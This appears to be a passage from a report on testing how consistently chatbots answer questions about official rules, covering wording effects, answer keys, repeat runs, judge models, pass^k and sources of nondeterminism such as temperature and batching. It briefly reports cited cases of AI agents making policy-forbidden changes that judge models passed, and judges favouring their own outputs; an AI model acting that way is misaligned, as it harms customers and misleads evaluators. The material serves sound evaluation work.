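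Studies of the final answers disagree about the size of the effect. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) asked language models questions about legal interpretation in nine phrasings. Adding a negation to one phrasing changed the rate of "covered" judgments by 44 percentage points in one Llama model and 46 in another. *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, which is not about legal rules, found no statistically reliable shift in four models across 262 matched prompts. Screening of rewrites may explain part of the difference, since negations are easy to misread and a strict judge might well reject them.

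Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Which Differences Matter?*, separated the effect of wording from ordinary run-to-run variation. They sent a commercial decision service an original question and two equivalent rewrites, each twice and in random order. The random order keeps a change in the service during the test from looking like an effect of wording. The service's answers differed more between wordings than between repeats of the same wording. The rules were arithmetic, so the size of the effect may not carry over to law, but the design does.

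Leading questions can make a chatbot's answers more or less accurate. *FramingQA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on cases from law, finance and medicine. On multiple-choice questions, the models scored 55–62% with neutral wording, 70–90% when the question suggested the right answer, and 48–62% when it suggested a wrong one. A test that includes only helpful premises would overstate a chatbot's accuracy.

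Kim and colleagues also report that no model got every yes/no variant of any case right. This is a strict standard, because each case had at least 54 variants. A model with an independent 99% chance of answering each one correctly would get all 54 right only 58% of the time. The models were also older and weaker than today's best, and had to answer without reasoning first.

Earlier messages in a conversation can also affect the answer. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) placed real people's past chats before questions about eligibility for US benefits. Although the questions contained all the relevant facts, two open models' probability of answering "yes" varied with the gender and ethnicity of the person who wrote the earlier chat. A statistically detectable shift may be too small to turn a yes into a no, but starting a new conversation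 for each run avoids the problem.

### Secret and published questions

Publishing the questions lets other people check the answer key and repeat the test. It also lets the operator correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. Such corrections can be very narrow; Aesthetify's filter, for example, suppressed a single German word.

A language model may also have been trained on a published set. *Reasoners or Translators?* checks for this with a quiz that mixes the original text with four near-identical rewordings. A model that picks the original more often than chance was probably trained on it.

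A secret question set stops being secret on its first run, because the operator's log records every question. The tester can write variants that keep the rule but change the facts, for example by using a pension of £31,000 instead of £33,000. Holding back variants of the published questions can also help detect patching. If accuracy on the published questions rises from 60% to 95% in three months while accuracy on the variants stays at 60%, the operator has probably corrected only individual answers. To prove later that nobody altered the held-back questions, the tester can publish a cryptographic hash of the file on the day of the first test, which is a short code that no longer matches if anyone edits the file.

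### Keys that go out of date

The right answer to LITRG's question depends on which winter fuel payment the person means, because the rules changed twice in two years. In July 2024 the government restricted the payment to people on means-tested benefits, and in June 2025 it reopened it to other pensioners and announced the tax charge. HMRC's *Paying back the Winter Fuel Payment* (2026) says HMRC will not take back any payment received in the 2024 to 2025 tax year, so the answer for that year is "no". When LITRG asked in May 2026, the latest payment was from winter 2025. In December 2026 the same question may refer to a newer payment and to a tax year that has not finished, so the person can only estimate their income. The tester needs to record the date of every run, and should put the year in the question unless leaving it out is part of the test.

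Legal references also go out of date. Hansard (2026), the record of parliamentary debates, shows that a committee debated the charge as clause 55 of the Finance Bill. The clause became section 57 of the Act, and section 55 now concerns charities' investments, but HMRC's manual page still cites the Bill. The committee also considered an amendment to raise the £35,000 limit each year with inflation, which is a good reason to check the figure every April.

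Sometimes two respectable sources disagree. ICAEW's *How 2025 winter fuel payments will be taxed*, from the accountants' professional body, said people outside Scotland had to opt out separately each year. LITRG's guide of June 2026 says an opt-out lasts until the person reverses it. The department may have changed its procedure, or one page may be wrong. Until the department confirms which rule applies, the tester should leave any question about repeat opt-outs unscored.

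When a rule changes, the tester adds a new entry to the answer key with its own start date and keeps the old one. The tester then marks each run against the entry in force that day or, if the question specifies a tax year, the entry for that year.

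## Repeating the questions and scoring the answers

To measure stability, a tester asks each question many times under the same conditions and counts how often each operative answer appears. Any difference between two runs, such as a capital letter or a logged-in account, could explain a difference between the answers, so the tester has to keep such details constant or at least record them.

### The protocol for one run

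The tester pastes each question from a file so the text is identical every time. New York's auditors got a different result when they typed "nyc" instead of "NYC". Every run starts in a fresh conversation, with any memory of past chats turned off. The tester also records the account and location, because a chatbot may use saved details about a customer, and a company may have different refund rules in different countries.

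Runs should be hours apart where possible, because ten runs in one minute may all reach the same server or return stored copies of the first reply. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had language models mark the same items several times, and turned off the storage of replies so that each run produced a new one. A tester on a public web page can't turn off storage, but can space out the runs. They shouldn't be spread over weeks, because the operator may update the chatbot in the meantime. A reasonable schedule for ten runs is five rounds a day for two days, with every question asked once per round in a new random order.

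| What to store | Example |
|---|---|
| Question and wording | Parking deadline, wording 1 |
| Run | 4 of 10 |
| Time | 3 December 2026, 11:02 GMT |
| Route | Public web page |
| Account and location | Logged out; London |
| Version shown | None |
| Transcript | Saved page with links and warnings, plus a screenshot |
| Operative answer | Blank until all runs are finished |

The last field stays blank so that early results don't influence how anyone reads later replies. For the same reason, the people who code the replies should get them in random order, without dates.

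### The public page or a programming interface

A programming interface, or API, lets software send questions and collect replies without a web page. This makes a thousand runs easy, and the tester can often choose the model version and set the temperature. But sending questions straight to the vendor's model bypasses the operator's instructions, retrieval and output checks, so it tests only one component of the chatbot.

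A small technical choice can change the system under test. PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* (2026) has models calculate taxes and benefits for 100 US households. It forced many of them to reply through a "tool call", a structured message meant for software, so that answers came in a fixed format. For three Claude models, this switched off extended thinking, the reasoning they can do before answering. PolicyEngine noticed this, reran them without the forced call and marked the new scores beside the old ones.

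Testing through the public page avoids this problem but takes more work. In *TESSA*, Sillberg, Kemell and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot inside ChatGPT to explain the EU's AI Act to small companies. The platform provided no programming interface for it. They asked their chatbot and standard ChatGPT the same 100 questions three times each and collected all 600 replies by hand, which they acknowledge could have led to recording errors.

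To find out what the public gets, testers should mainly use the public page. A tester who needs more runs can ask roughly 20 of the questions ten times on the page and ten times through the interface, and use the interface for the rest only if the two sets of answers look alike. An operator can also check directly that both routes use the same model version, instructions and index.

### Scoring the operative answer

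After the runs, a coder reads each reply and writes down its operative answer, following the rules in the answer key. "30 days", "14 days", "it depends on the date of the fine" and a refusal count as four different answers. The coder records whether the answer is right in a separate column, because a chatbot can give the same wrong answer every time.

It is tempting to skip this step and let software measure how similar the texts are, but text similarity can be badly misleading. Take three replies to the question about the parking fine:

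- **A:** You have 30 days to contest this fine.
- **B:** You have 14 days to contest this fine.
- **C:** The deadline for an appeal is thirty days after issue.

Cosine similarity, a common measure, runs from 0 to 1 when it compares word counts. If no word appears twice in a text, the score is the number of shared words divided by the square root of the product of the two lengths. A and B share seven of their eight words, so they score 7/8, or 0.88. A and C share only the word "days", so they score 1/√(8 × 10), or 0.11. The score is therefore high for two replies that would send a driver to the post office on different dates, and low for two that agree. Comparing embeddings would show that A and C are related, but it can still rate A and B as very close.

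In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants*, Siebers and Frantz (2026) had the model DeepSeek answer 44 questions about a research paper eight times, each time in a new context. The average cosine similarity between runs was 0.664, below the 0.8 they count as close agreement. But they concluded that the answers to factual and descriptive questions differed mainly in wording, and they treat cosine similarity as only a rough sign that two texts cover the same topic. Answers were also much less similar for questions that asked for reasons (0.551) than for questions that asked for a description (0.750), so a chatbot would get a lower similarity score for explaining a rule.

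### Grouping answers by what they imply

Software can better compare what replies mean by testing for entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two replies mean the same thing if each entails the other. A tester can use this to group the replies to a question by meaning and count how many fall into each group.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar used this idea in 2023 to define semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's answers spread across different meanings. If *p* is the share of replies in a group, the entropy is the sum over all groups of −*p* log₂ *p*. It is 0 bits when every reply means the same thing and 1 bit when the replies split evenly between two meanings. The original method also uses the model's probability for each reply. Outside testers usually can't see those probabilities, so they count replies instead.

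Mutual entailment is too strict for whole replies. "You have 30 days, and you can appeal online" entails "You have 30 days", but the second reply doesn't entail the first, so the two would be put in separate groups even though they give the same deadline. Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, reduced this problem by comparing only the sentences relevant to the question. They put 270 real questions about online security and privacy to five models, ten times each. Judge models, which are language models that score other models' answers, picked out the relevant sentences. A smaller model then scored all 45 pairs of each model's replies to each question for entailment in both directions. In a check on 50 pairs, this method matched the researchers' judgement better than two similarity measures did.

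They counted a question as consistently answered if its average score over the 45 pairs was above 0.5, which is a lenient threshold. Suppose seven of the ten replies give 30 days and three give 14, and each pair scores 1 if the replies agree and 0 if they don't. The seven form 21 agreeing pairs and the three form 3, so the average is 24/45, or 0.53. The question passes even though three of the ten replies gave a different deadline. For questions about rules, it is safer to publish how many replies gave each answer.

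### Judge models can be unstable too

Asking 60 questions 20 times each produces 1,200 replies, and many testers will want to use a judge model to code them. But judges also vary from run to run. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark for answers in the form of lists, had a judge score the same 9,045 answers five times. Between 86% and 90% of the answers got the same score every time, depending on which model had written them. The average scores moved by less than 0.002 because the changes in individual scores cancelled out.

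A judge like that is good enough for comparing average accuracy, but a stability test depends on individual replies. Suppose a chatbot gives the right deadline in all ten runs and the judge misreads 5% of replies. The judge would code all ten correctly only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), so about four in ten questions with perfectly stable answers would look unstable. With a 2% error rate, nearly one in five still would.

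Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found even more variation. Two small OpenAI models chose the better of two responses, 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the same model's majority verdict on that task. A majority vote needed 11 repeats to match the 50-run result 95% of the time. But Yagubyan chose responses of similar quality and used a temperature of 1. A judge that only has to read a deadline off a page has a much easier task, so its verdicts should vary less. A low temperature also reduces variation. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges repeated over 95% of their verdicts at a temperature of 0, but as few as 70% at 1.

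The more serious danger is a judge that repeats the same mistake. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, had AI agents handle 2,160 simulated customer requests to an airline and a shop. A judge model that read the transcripts gave the same verdict twice in 98.2% of cases, but it agreed with the benchmark's answer key in only 56.2%. Part of that gap could come from faults in the key, but a human check gave stronger evidence of the judge's mistakes. Two people found 11 cases in which the agent had made a change that the policy forbade, such as cancelling a booking that could not be cancelled. The conversations had ended politely, and the judge passed at least ten of them. A stronger judge passed six. When Im also gave the stronger judge the policy, it caught all 11 but wrongly failed most of the correct cases.

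The judge in a stability test should therefore only classify each reply, not rate its quality. It can copy out the sentence that answers the question and then pick the matching code from the answer key. Ordinary software can compare the codes.

### Checking the judge against people

People still have to check a sample, and they should code it without seeing the judge's results. In a preliminary review assisted by a language model, 90% of answers from Sillberg and colleagues' chatbot were rated as fully matching the expected ones, compared with 83% for standard ChatGPT. After a lawyer reviewed the classifications, the figures fell to 71% and 70%, reducing the chatbot's lead from seven percentage points to one.

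Raw agreement between a judge and a person can look impressive when most answers are the same. Suppose people code 200 replies and find 180 that say 30 days and 20 that say something else. A useless judge that codes everything as "30 days" would agree with them 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

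The useless judge gets a kappa of 0. A better judge might code 174 of the 180 correctly and find 12 of the 20.

| | Judge: 30 days | Judge: something else |
|---|---|---|
| People: 30 days | 174 | 6 |
| People: something else | 8 | 12 |

Observed agreement is 186/200, or 93%. The people chose "30 days" for 90% of the replies and the judge for 91%, so agreement by chance would be 0.90 × 0.91 + 0.10 × 0.09, or 82.8%. Kappa is (0.93 − 0.828)/(1 − 0.828), or about 0.59. Unlike the agreement rate and kappa, the table shows that the judge missed 8 of the 20 unusual answers, which are the ones a stability test is meant to find.

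Norman and colleagues found a similar gap between agreement and kappa in all 21 judges they tested. On a widely used set of human preferences, the judge with the highest kappa agreed with people 85% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.51. They also found two judges that were highly repeatable but clearly favoured responses in one position, either first or second. If a judge compares two replies, the tester should present them in both orders.

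A tester can limit the effect of coding errors with little work. People read every reply that the judge coded differently from the majority for that question, to remove false alarms. They also read a random sample of the majority replies, to estimate how many real differences the judge missed. If possible, the judge should come from a different vendor than the chatbot's model, since two of the three judges used by Kim, Wu and colleagues gave their highest average scores to their own responses. The tester should also use a pinned version of the judge and, if the vendor retires it, have the new judge re-mark the stored replies from earlier tests before comparing results.

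### The measures, worked on ten runs

Suppose the coding is finished, and eight of ten runs gave the right deadline of 30 days while two gave 14.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the commonest answer | 8/10 | 80% |
| Chance that two people get different answers | 1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) | 32% |
| Semantic entropy | −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 | 0.72 bits |
| Chance that five runs are all right | 0.8⁵ | 33% |

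The share of the most common answer is the easiest measure to explain to a manager or a journalist, but it doesn't reflect how the other answers are split. If the other two replies had given 14 and 60 days, the share would still be 80%, but the chance of a disagreement would rise to 34% and the entropy to 0.92 bits.

The chance that two people get different answers is probably the best single measure for the public, because it describes something that happens to them. One way to calculate it is to square each answer's share of the runs, add the squares and subtract the total from 1. If eight of ten runs give one answer and two give another, the result is 32%. With few runs, this method slightly understates the problem because it counts each run as matching itself. Counting only pairs of separate runs gives 8 × 2 = 16 differing pairs out of 45, or 36%. A tester with ten runs or fewer should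 publish the figure based on separate runs.

Entropy is useful for ranking questions by how much their answers vary, but few readers will know what 0.72 bits means for a driver who has been fined.

None of these three measures depends on which answer is right. If the correct deadline were 14 days, they would stay the same, but the chance of five right answers in a row would fall from 33% to 0.03%. In the study by Kim, Wu and colleagues, the most consistent of the five models also had the lowest average quality. A report on stability should therefore include at least one measure that uses the answer key and one that doesn't.

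All of these scores also count every difference equally. A chatbot that answers "30 days" in some runs and "29 days" in others gets the same score as one that alternates between 30 and 14 days, or between 30 days and a refusal, so the tester has to list the actual answers beside the score.

### pass^k and the τ-bench tests

The chance that all *k* runs are correct is called pass^k, a term from τ-bench, a 2024 test by Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents. As *k* grows, pass^k falls, while the similarly named pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* runs is correct, rises. If *c* of *n* runs succeed, τ-bench estimates pass^k by dividing the number of ways to choose *k* successful runs by the number of ways to choose any *k* runs. For eight successes in ten runs and a *k* of 5, that is 56/252, or 22%. Raising the success rate to the power of *k* gives 0.8⁵, or 33%, but this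 method tends to give too high an estimate when there are few runs.

In τ-bench, a language model plays a customer with a request, such as changing a flight. The agent has a written policy and a set of tools for looking up and changing records. At the end, software checks whether the database is in the correct state. *MUA-RL* (2025), which used the benchmark, lists 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, each meant to have a single correct outcome. A second version, τ²-bench, released in June 2025, added 114 telecom tasks in which the customer also has to act, as in real technical support.

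A third version, from March 2026, is closer to a chatbot that answers questions about rules. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes its 97 banking tasks, in which the agent must find the right policies among 698 documents. Each task needs information from 18.6 documents on average. Microsoft's Thinkingbox applies the same idea to 507 business tasks, including insurance and hotel bookings, and *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Guy, 2026) reports the chance of success in all 20 runs.

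| Test and model | One run | All *k* runs | All *k* runs, if every task were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench retail, 2024: GPT-4o | about 61% | about 25% (*k* = 8) | 2% |
| τ-Banking, March 2026: GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% (*k* = 4) | 0.4% |
| τ-Banking, May 2026: GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% (*k* = 4) | 2% |
| Thinkingbox, August 2026: Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% (*k* = 20) | under 0.01% |
| Thinkingbox, August 2026: Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% (*k* = 20) | 0.03% |

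The banking figures come from Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, which Barres (2026), one of the benchmark's developers, dates to 13 May. Scores have risen since then. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* ranks Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3, but does not report pass^k. Sierra reports that by the spring the best models were already passing more than 80% of the older airline, retail and telecom tasks on a single run.

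The last column of the table shows what pass^k would be if a model had the same chance of success on every task. The real figures are far higher, so the failures must be concentrated in certain tasks. Claude Opus 5 apparently succeeds reliably on nearly half the Thinkingbox tasks and fails at least sometimes on the rest. Pass^k also separates models that look similar on one run. Claude Opus 5 leads Kimi-K3 by 9 points on a single run and by 30 points when all 20 runs must succeed.

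These scores don't transfer directly to a chatbot that only answers questions. An agent must complete a chain of steps, and one mistake fails the whole task. The simulated customer may also phrase things differently each time, so a drop in pass^k can reflect changes in wording as well as run-to-run variation. For a chatbot, a tester can apply the same formula to a question with fixed text and count a run as successful if the operative answer matches the answer key.

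The answer key needs as much checking as the chatbot. A Princeton leaderboard page, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, warns that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known faults, such as wrong answers in the key or contradictory policies. If the key is wrong, a chatbot that gives the right answer every time is marked wrong every time. Sierra corrected many tasks in the 2026 version, so scores from before and after are not comparable.

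### How many runs are enough

The number of runs depends on how rare an answer the tester wants to catch. If a wrong answer comes up with probability *p* on each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an answer that appears one time in ten:

| Runs | Chance of seeing it at least once |
|---|---|
| 3 | 27% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |
| 29 | 95% |

Published tests often ask each question three times, which is too few to reliably catch infrequent answers. Sillberg and colleagues rated 98 of 100 questions as stable for both chatbots after three runs each. That is good evidence that the answers did not vary wildly, but a question that a chatbot got wrong one time in ten would usually still have been rated stable. To have a 95% chance of seeing an answer at least once, a tester needs 59 runs if it appears one time in twenty and 299 if it appears one time in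 a hundred.

By the same formula, if 30 runs all give the same answer, the tester can be 95% confident only that other answers appear less than about 10% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a good approximation of this limit. An operator that wants to claim that other answers to a question about evictions appear less than 1% of the time therefore needs about 300 runs without a different answer.

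Ten runs also give only a rough estimate of how the answers split. For a result of eight out of ten, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 49% to 94%. For 80 out of 100, it narrows to between 71% and 87%. Scores of 80% and 90% on ten runs each are therefore not enough to rank one question as more stable than another.

### Splitting a budget between questions and repeats

A tester who asks 50 questions 20 times each gets 1,000 replies but learns less about the chatbot's accuracy than by asking 1,000 different questions. If the chatbot gets the same questions right and wrong on every run, the 19 repeats of each question add nothing to what the first run showed about accuracy. The tester has still covered only 50 of the questions the public might ask, and a different 50 could have produced quite a different score.

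The loss depends on how similar the results are across runs of the same question. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 if a question's runs are no more alike than runs of different questions and 1 if they always have the same result. With *m* runs per question, the effective sample size is the total number of replies divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. If ρ is 0.5, 1,000 replies with 20 runs per question give as much information as single replies to about 95 different questions (1,000/10.5).

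The simplest way to get the margin of error right is to average each question's scores across its runs, then treat those averages as the data. If software treats all 1,000 replies as independent, the margin will be far too narrow.

The next table shows the trade-off for a budget of 1,000 runs, assuming 80% accuracy and a ρ of 0.5. The last column gives the chance of noticing that a particular question has two answers when one of them appears 10% of the time.

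| Questions | Runs of each | Margin of error for accuracy | Chance of noticing both answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | ±2.5 points | 0% |
| 200 | 5 | ±4.3 points | 41% |
| 100 | 10 | ±5.8 points | 65% |
| 33 | 30 | ±9.8 points | 96% |

The best row depends on which of the two columns matters more to the tester. If the tester only wants to know how often, on average, two people asking the same question get different answers, the best use of the budget is to ask 500 questions twice each. The share of questions whose two answers differ is a direct estimate of that rate, and if it is 10%, the margin of error is less than three points either way. But this design gives almost no information about any particular question, so the operator would not know what to fix.

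Consistent answers across many questions don't guarantee that each question is stable. If a chatbot answers each of 100 questions the same way in all ten runs, the average rate of deviation across them is probably below 0.3%. But one of those questions could still get a different answer a quarter of the time, with none of those deviations happening to appear in its ten runs.

A mixed design, which repeats some questions more than others, usually works best when some wrong answers do much more harm than others. The advice chatbot's tester chose 60 questions, 20 of which concern eviction deadlines. Running every question 10 times would take 600 runs, and running each eviction question another 30 times would take 600 more. For each eviction question, the tester would then have a 98.5% chance of seeing at least once an answer that the chatbot gives one time in ten. For each question on opening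 hours or heating payments, the chance would be about 65%.

The tester should decide on the extra runs before seeing any results. The tester can also reasonably repeat questions that looked unstable in the first round, but should then estimate their stability from the new runs alone. Some of those questions will have been picked because their first ten runs happened to vary unusually much, and including those runs would make the chatbot look less stable than it is.

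## Why answers differ minutes apart

A chatbot can give two people different answers within minutes even if nobody has changed the model, its instructions or the official text. Much of this variation arises because the language model picks its words partly at random. Some comes from rounding in the computer's arithmetic, which can change a reply even when the operator has turned off random word choice.

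### How temperature works

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it scores every token in its vocabulary. Software converts the scores into probabilities and picks one token at random, weighted by those probabilities. The model then scores every token again for the next position, based on the question and the reply so far.

The temperature, *T*, enters when the software converts the scores:

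probability of a word = exp(its score / *T*) / sum of exp(score / *T*) over all words

Here exp(*x*) means *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. Suppose a New Yorker asks whether landlords must accept housing vouchers, and only two words could plausibly begin the reply: "Yes", with a score of 2, and "No", with a score of 1. At temperature 1, the probability of "Yes" is 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. At temperature 0.5, the scores double to 4 and 2, and the probability of "Yes" rises to 88%.

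| Temperature | Chance of "Yes" if the scores are 2 and 1 | Chance of "Yes" if the scores are 2 and 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 55% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 62% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

Software divides each word's score by the temperature. Since it can't divide by zero, it treats a temperature of 0 as an instruction to choose the word with the highest score. Above 0, lowering the temperature makes answers much steadier when one word scores clearly higher than the rest, but helps little when the top two scores are close. Lowering the temperature never changes which word scores highest, so it can make a correct answer rarer. If "No" were correct but "Yes" scored higher, 27% of people might get "No" at temperature 1 and fewer than 1% at 0.2.

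Yagubyan measured the effect of temperature on the two small OpenAI models choosing the better of two responses. Lowering it from 1 to 0 cut the share of verdicts that differed from the model's usual one from 13.3% to 2.8% in one model, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% in the other. On one of the 29 tasks, the second model's verdicts still split evenly at temperature 0.

Operators of newer models often can't set the temperature. OpenAI's reasoning models reject requests that set one, according to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study that tested language models on a graduate economics exam. DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts a temperature setting, but it has no effect. Google recommends leaving its Gemini 3 models at 1.0 because lower values may make them worse at complex tasks, according to *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026).

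In October 2026, Suzuki requested temperature 0 from 14 commercial deployments, meaning models reached through a particular vendor's service (*Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, 2026). Eight rejected the setting, four ignored it, and only the two deployments of Claude Haiku 4.5, an older model, used it. Advice to "set the temperature to 0" is therefore out of date for many current models.

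### How one word shapes the rest

Every word in a reply affects the words after it. If a reply opens with "No", the most likely continuation is a set of reasons for "no", so one random word choice can lead to a fluent, well-argued paragraph. The reader can't tell that "Yes" was nearly as likely.

Small chances of variation also add up over a long reply. If each of 200 steps had a 1% chance of departing from the most common wording, only about 13% of replies would match that wording throughout (0.99²⁰⁰). Long replies will therefore often differ in wording even when they give the same deadline or sum.

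Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, so chance affects each step of the working as well as the answer. Two runs can reach the same conclusion through different reasoning. In *Wrong and More Confident*, DeepSeek R1 solved the same problem twice, and both final answers were correct and identical, but the derivations differed token by token.

The reasoning a model generates on the way to an answer can also change its conclusion. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had a legal expert read pairs of replies in which the same model, told to think step by step, had favoured opposite parties to the same lawsuit. The expert found no unsound analysis in any of them; the replies differed in the weight they gave each argument. In one case, the answer depended on whether a restriction on commercial speech went further than necessary, and models concluded that it did in some runs but not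 in others.

More reasoning may make a model's conclusions more stable. Suzuki repeated the test on eight deployments with reasoning turned down as far as the vendor allowed, and in seven of them the verdict changed between runs on more prompts than before. For GPT-6 Luna, through OpenAI's own service, the number rose from 14 to 42 out of 70. Some of that rise may be an artefact, because a few of this model's calls reached the length limit without a usable answer, and Suzuki counted those as changes. Still, the increase across seven deployments suggests a real effect. Longer reasoning may give a model more chances to correct an unlucky early step.

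### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same reply

At temperature 0 the software always picks the word with the highest score, so the same request should produce the same reply. It often doesn't, because the scores can change slightly between runs.

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits can get two answers for 1,000 + 4 + 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the second 4. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and then 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real models keep more digits, but they perform vast numbers of additions for every word.

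A graphics processor (GPU) splits its work among many cores, which finish at unpredictable times. This is a common explanation for the changing order, but Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) argues that it is not the main cause. Repeating the same matrix multiplication on a GPU gives a result that is identical to the last digit, even though the cores work in parallel.

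The article attributes the differences to batching instead. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. When the batch is large, each core can carry out whole sums by itself, but when it is small, the software may split a sum between cores to keep them all busy, which changes the order of the additions. The same question can therefore get slightly different scores at a busy moment and a quiet one. The number of requests that arrive together can affect the reply, although other users' text doesn't leak into it.

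These rounding differences are tiny, so at temperature 0 they can change a word only when two words have nearly the same score. Rounding won't matter if "Yes" leads "No" by a full point, but if "Yes" leads only slightly, rounding can put "No" ahead, and the rest of the reply then follows from "No".

The temperature formula also shows which probabilities change most when the scores shift slightly. In the two-word case at temperature 1, a small change in the gap between the scores changes the probability of "Yes", *p*, by about *p*(1 − *p*) times that amount. That factor is 0.25 when *p* is 50%, but only about 0.01 when *p* is 99%. Measurements broadly fit this pattern. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four small open models in batches of different sizes and recorded the probability of each word. Rounding noticeably shifted probabilities between about 0.1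 and 0.9 but had much less effect on those near 0 or 1. They conclude that shorter answers are probably less affected, which would help a chatbot that gives a deadline in one sentence.

### A thousand identical requests

Thinking Machines Lab tested how much difference batching makes by giving a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to his date of birth. From the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as his birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

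Both are true, so this first split wouldn't mislead anyone. The figure of 80 is a count of differences in text, and a tester who counted only differences in the substance of the answers would probably have found far fewer.

Rounding can also change a verdict. Suzuki ran an open model, Gemma 4 31B, on one server and set it to always choose the highest-scoring word. The model judged whether documents met a requirement while eight senders submitted prompts at once. With ordinary batching, the text of the reply varied on 58 of 70 prompts, and the verdict varied on 5. With a setting that keeps the order of addition fixed, all 350 replies matched those the model gave when it received one request at a time. The two tests differed only in that setting, so batching must have caused the changes.

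### Keeping the order of addition fixed

Thinking Machines Lab calls its method batch-invariant because the size of the batch no longer affects the result. Part of the method is to fix the size of the pieces into which the software splits a long sum. Ordinary software might split 1,000 numbers into four pieces of 250 one time and into a different number of pieces another time. The batch-invariant version always splits them into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however busy the server is. With this method, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical.

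The method is slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

Two widely used open-source programs for running models have since adopted the idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that the new mode slows SGLang by 34% on average. In its tests, 50 trials of one prompt produced 18 different outputs in the normal mode and one in the new mode. SGLang also lets the operator give each request a seed, a number that determines the random picks. The same request with the same seed then gets the same reply, even above temperature 0.

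The other program, vLLM, has a similar setting. An earlier version of its documentation limited the setting to recent NVIDIA chips, but vLLM's *Batch Invariance* now also lists chips from AMD and Intel. Suzuki measured an 18% slowdown with this setting and found that one of three models, Qwen3.8-27B, could not run with it.

An operator can turn these settings on only if it controls the servers that run the model, and a council that buys access to a vendor's model usually doesn't control them. The settings also don't guarantee the same reply on different hardware. When Suzuki moved the Gemma system to another type of GPU, 30 of 650 verdicts changed even though the prompts were identical.

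### Routing, checks and accounts

Chatbots such as GOV.UK Chat run routing steps and checks before and after the model writes a reply, and these can also give a different result on another run.

Models usually give consistent results when a test is repeated, but not always. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) had 12 models judge the same material five times at temperature 0. The lowest rate of agreement between runs was 95.5%. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether models refused or complied with 876 safety-test prompts under different temperatures and random seeds. More than half of the prompts got the same result every time, but 14% fell below the study's threshold for stability. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate at which results flipped rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1.

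Most questions about rules aren't borderline cases for refusal, so the rate for an official chatbot should be lower. But small rates add up when a question passes through several checks. Suppose each of three checks independently gives its usual result 99% of the time. All three would do so in 97% of runs, and the chance of at least one unusual result in ten runs would be 26% (1 − 0.99³⁰). About a quarter of questions would then look unstable even if the model that writes the replies always gave the same reply to the same question.

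The chatbot first refused to answer the New York auditors' question about restaurant trash, then answered it. A routing step or check may have produced a different result the second time, or the chatbot may have been updated between the two attempts.

Two people may also get different answers because of their accounts. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) tested whether vendors give some accounts a better configuration than others. It ran the same set of questions three times on each of three same-tier accounts per vendor and found no reliable difference in accuracy between accounts. The comparison used average scores, so two accounts could still have received opposite answers to particular questions.

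Memory and location are a more obvious risk with general assistants. In *What AI Gets Right (and Very Wrong) About Taxes*, Woock describes a test in which three staff members at NerdWallet, a personal-finance site, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same seven tax questions, producing 63 transcripts. The testers began each chat by telling the chatbot to forget all previous chats and assume nothing about them. Replies still used biographical details from earlier questions, and one apparently used the location of a tester's network connection to decide where the tester should file. Some of the differences between the answers the testers received may therefore have come from what the chatbots had stored about each of them.

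### How often answers change

No study here repeated questions to an official chatbot enough times to measure how often its answers change, so the best evidence comes from general models and tools built on them. In published tests of these, answers changed for anywhere from none to about half of the questions.

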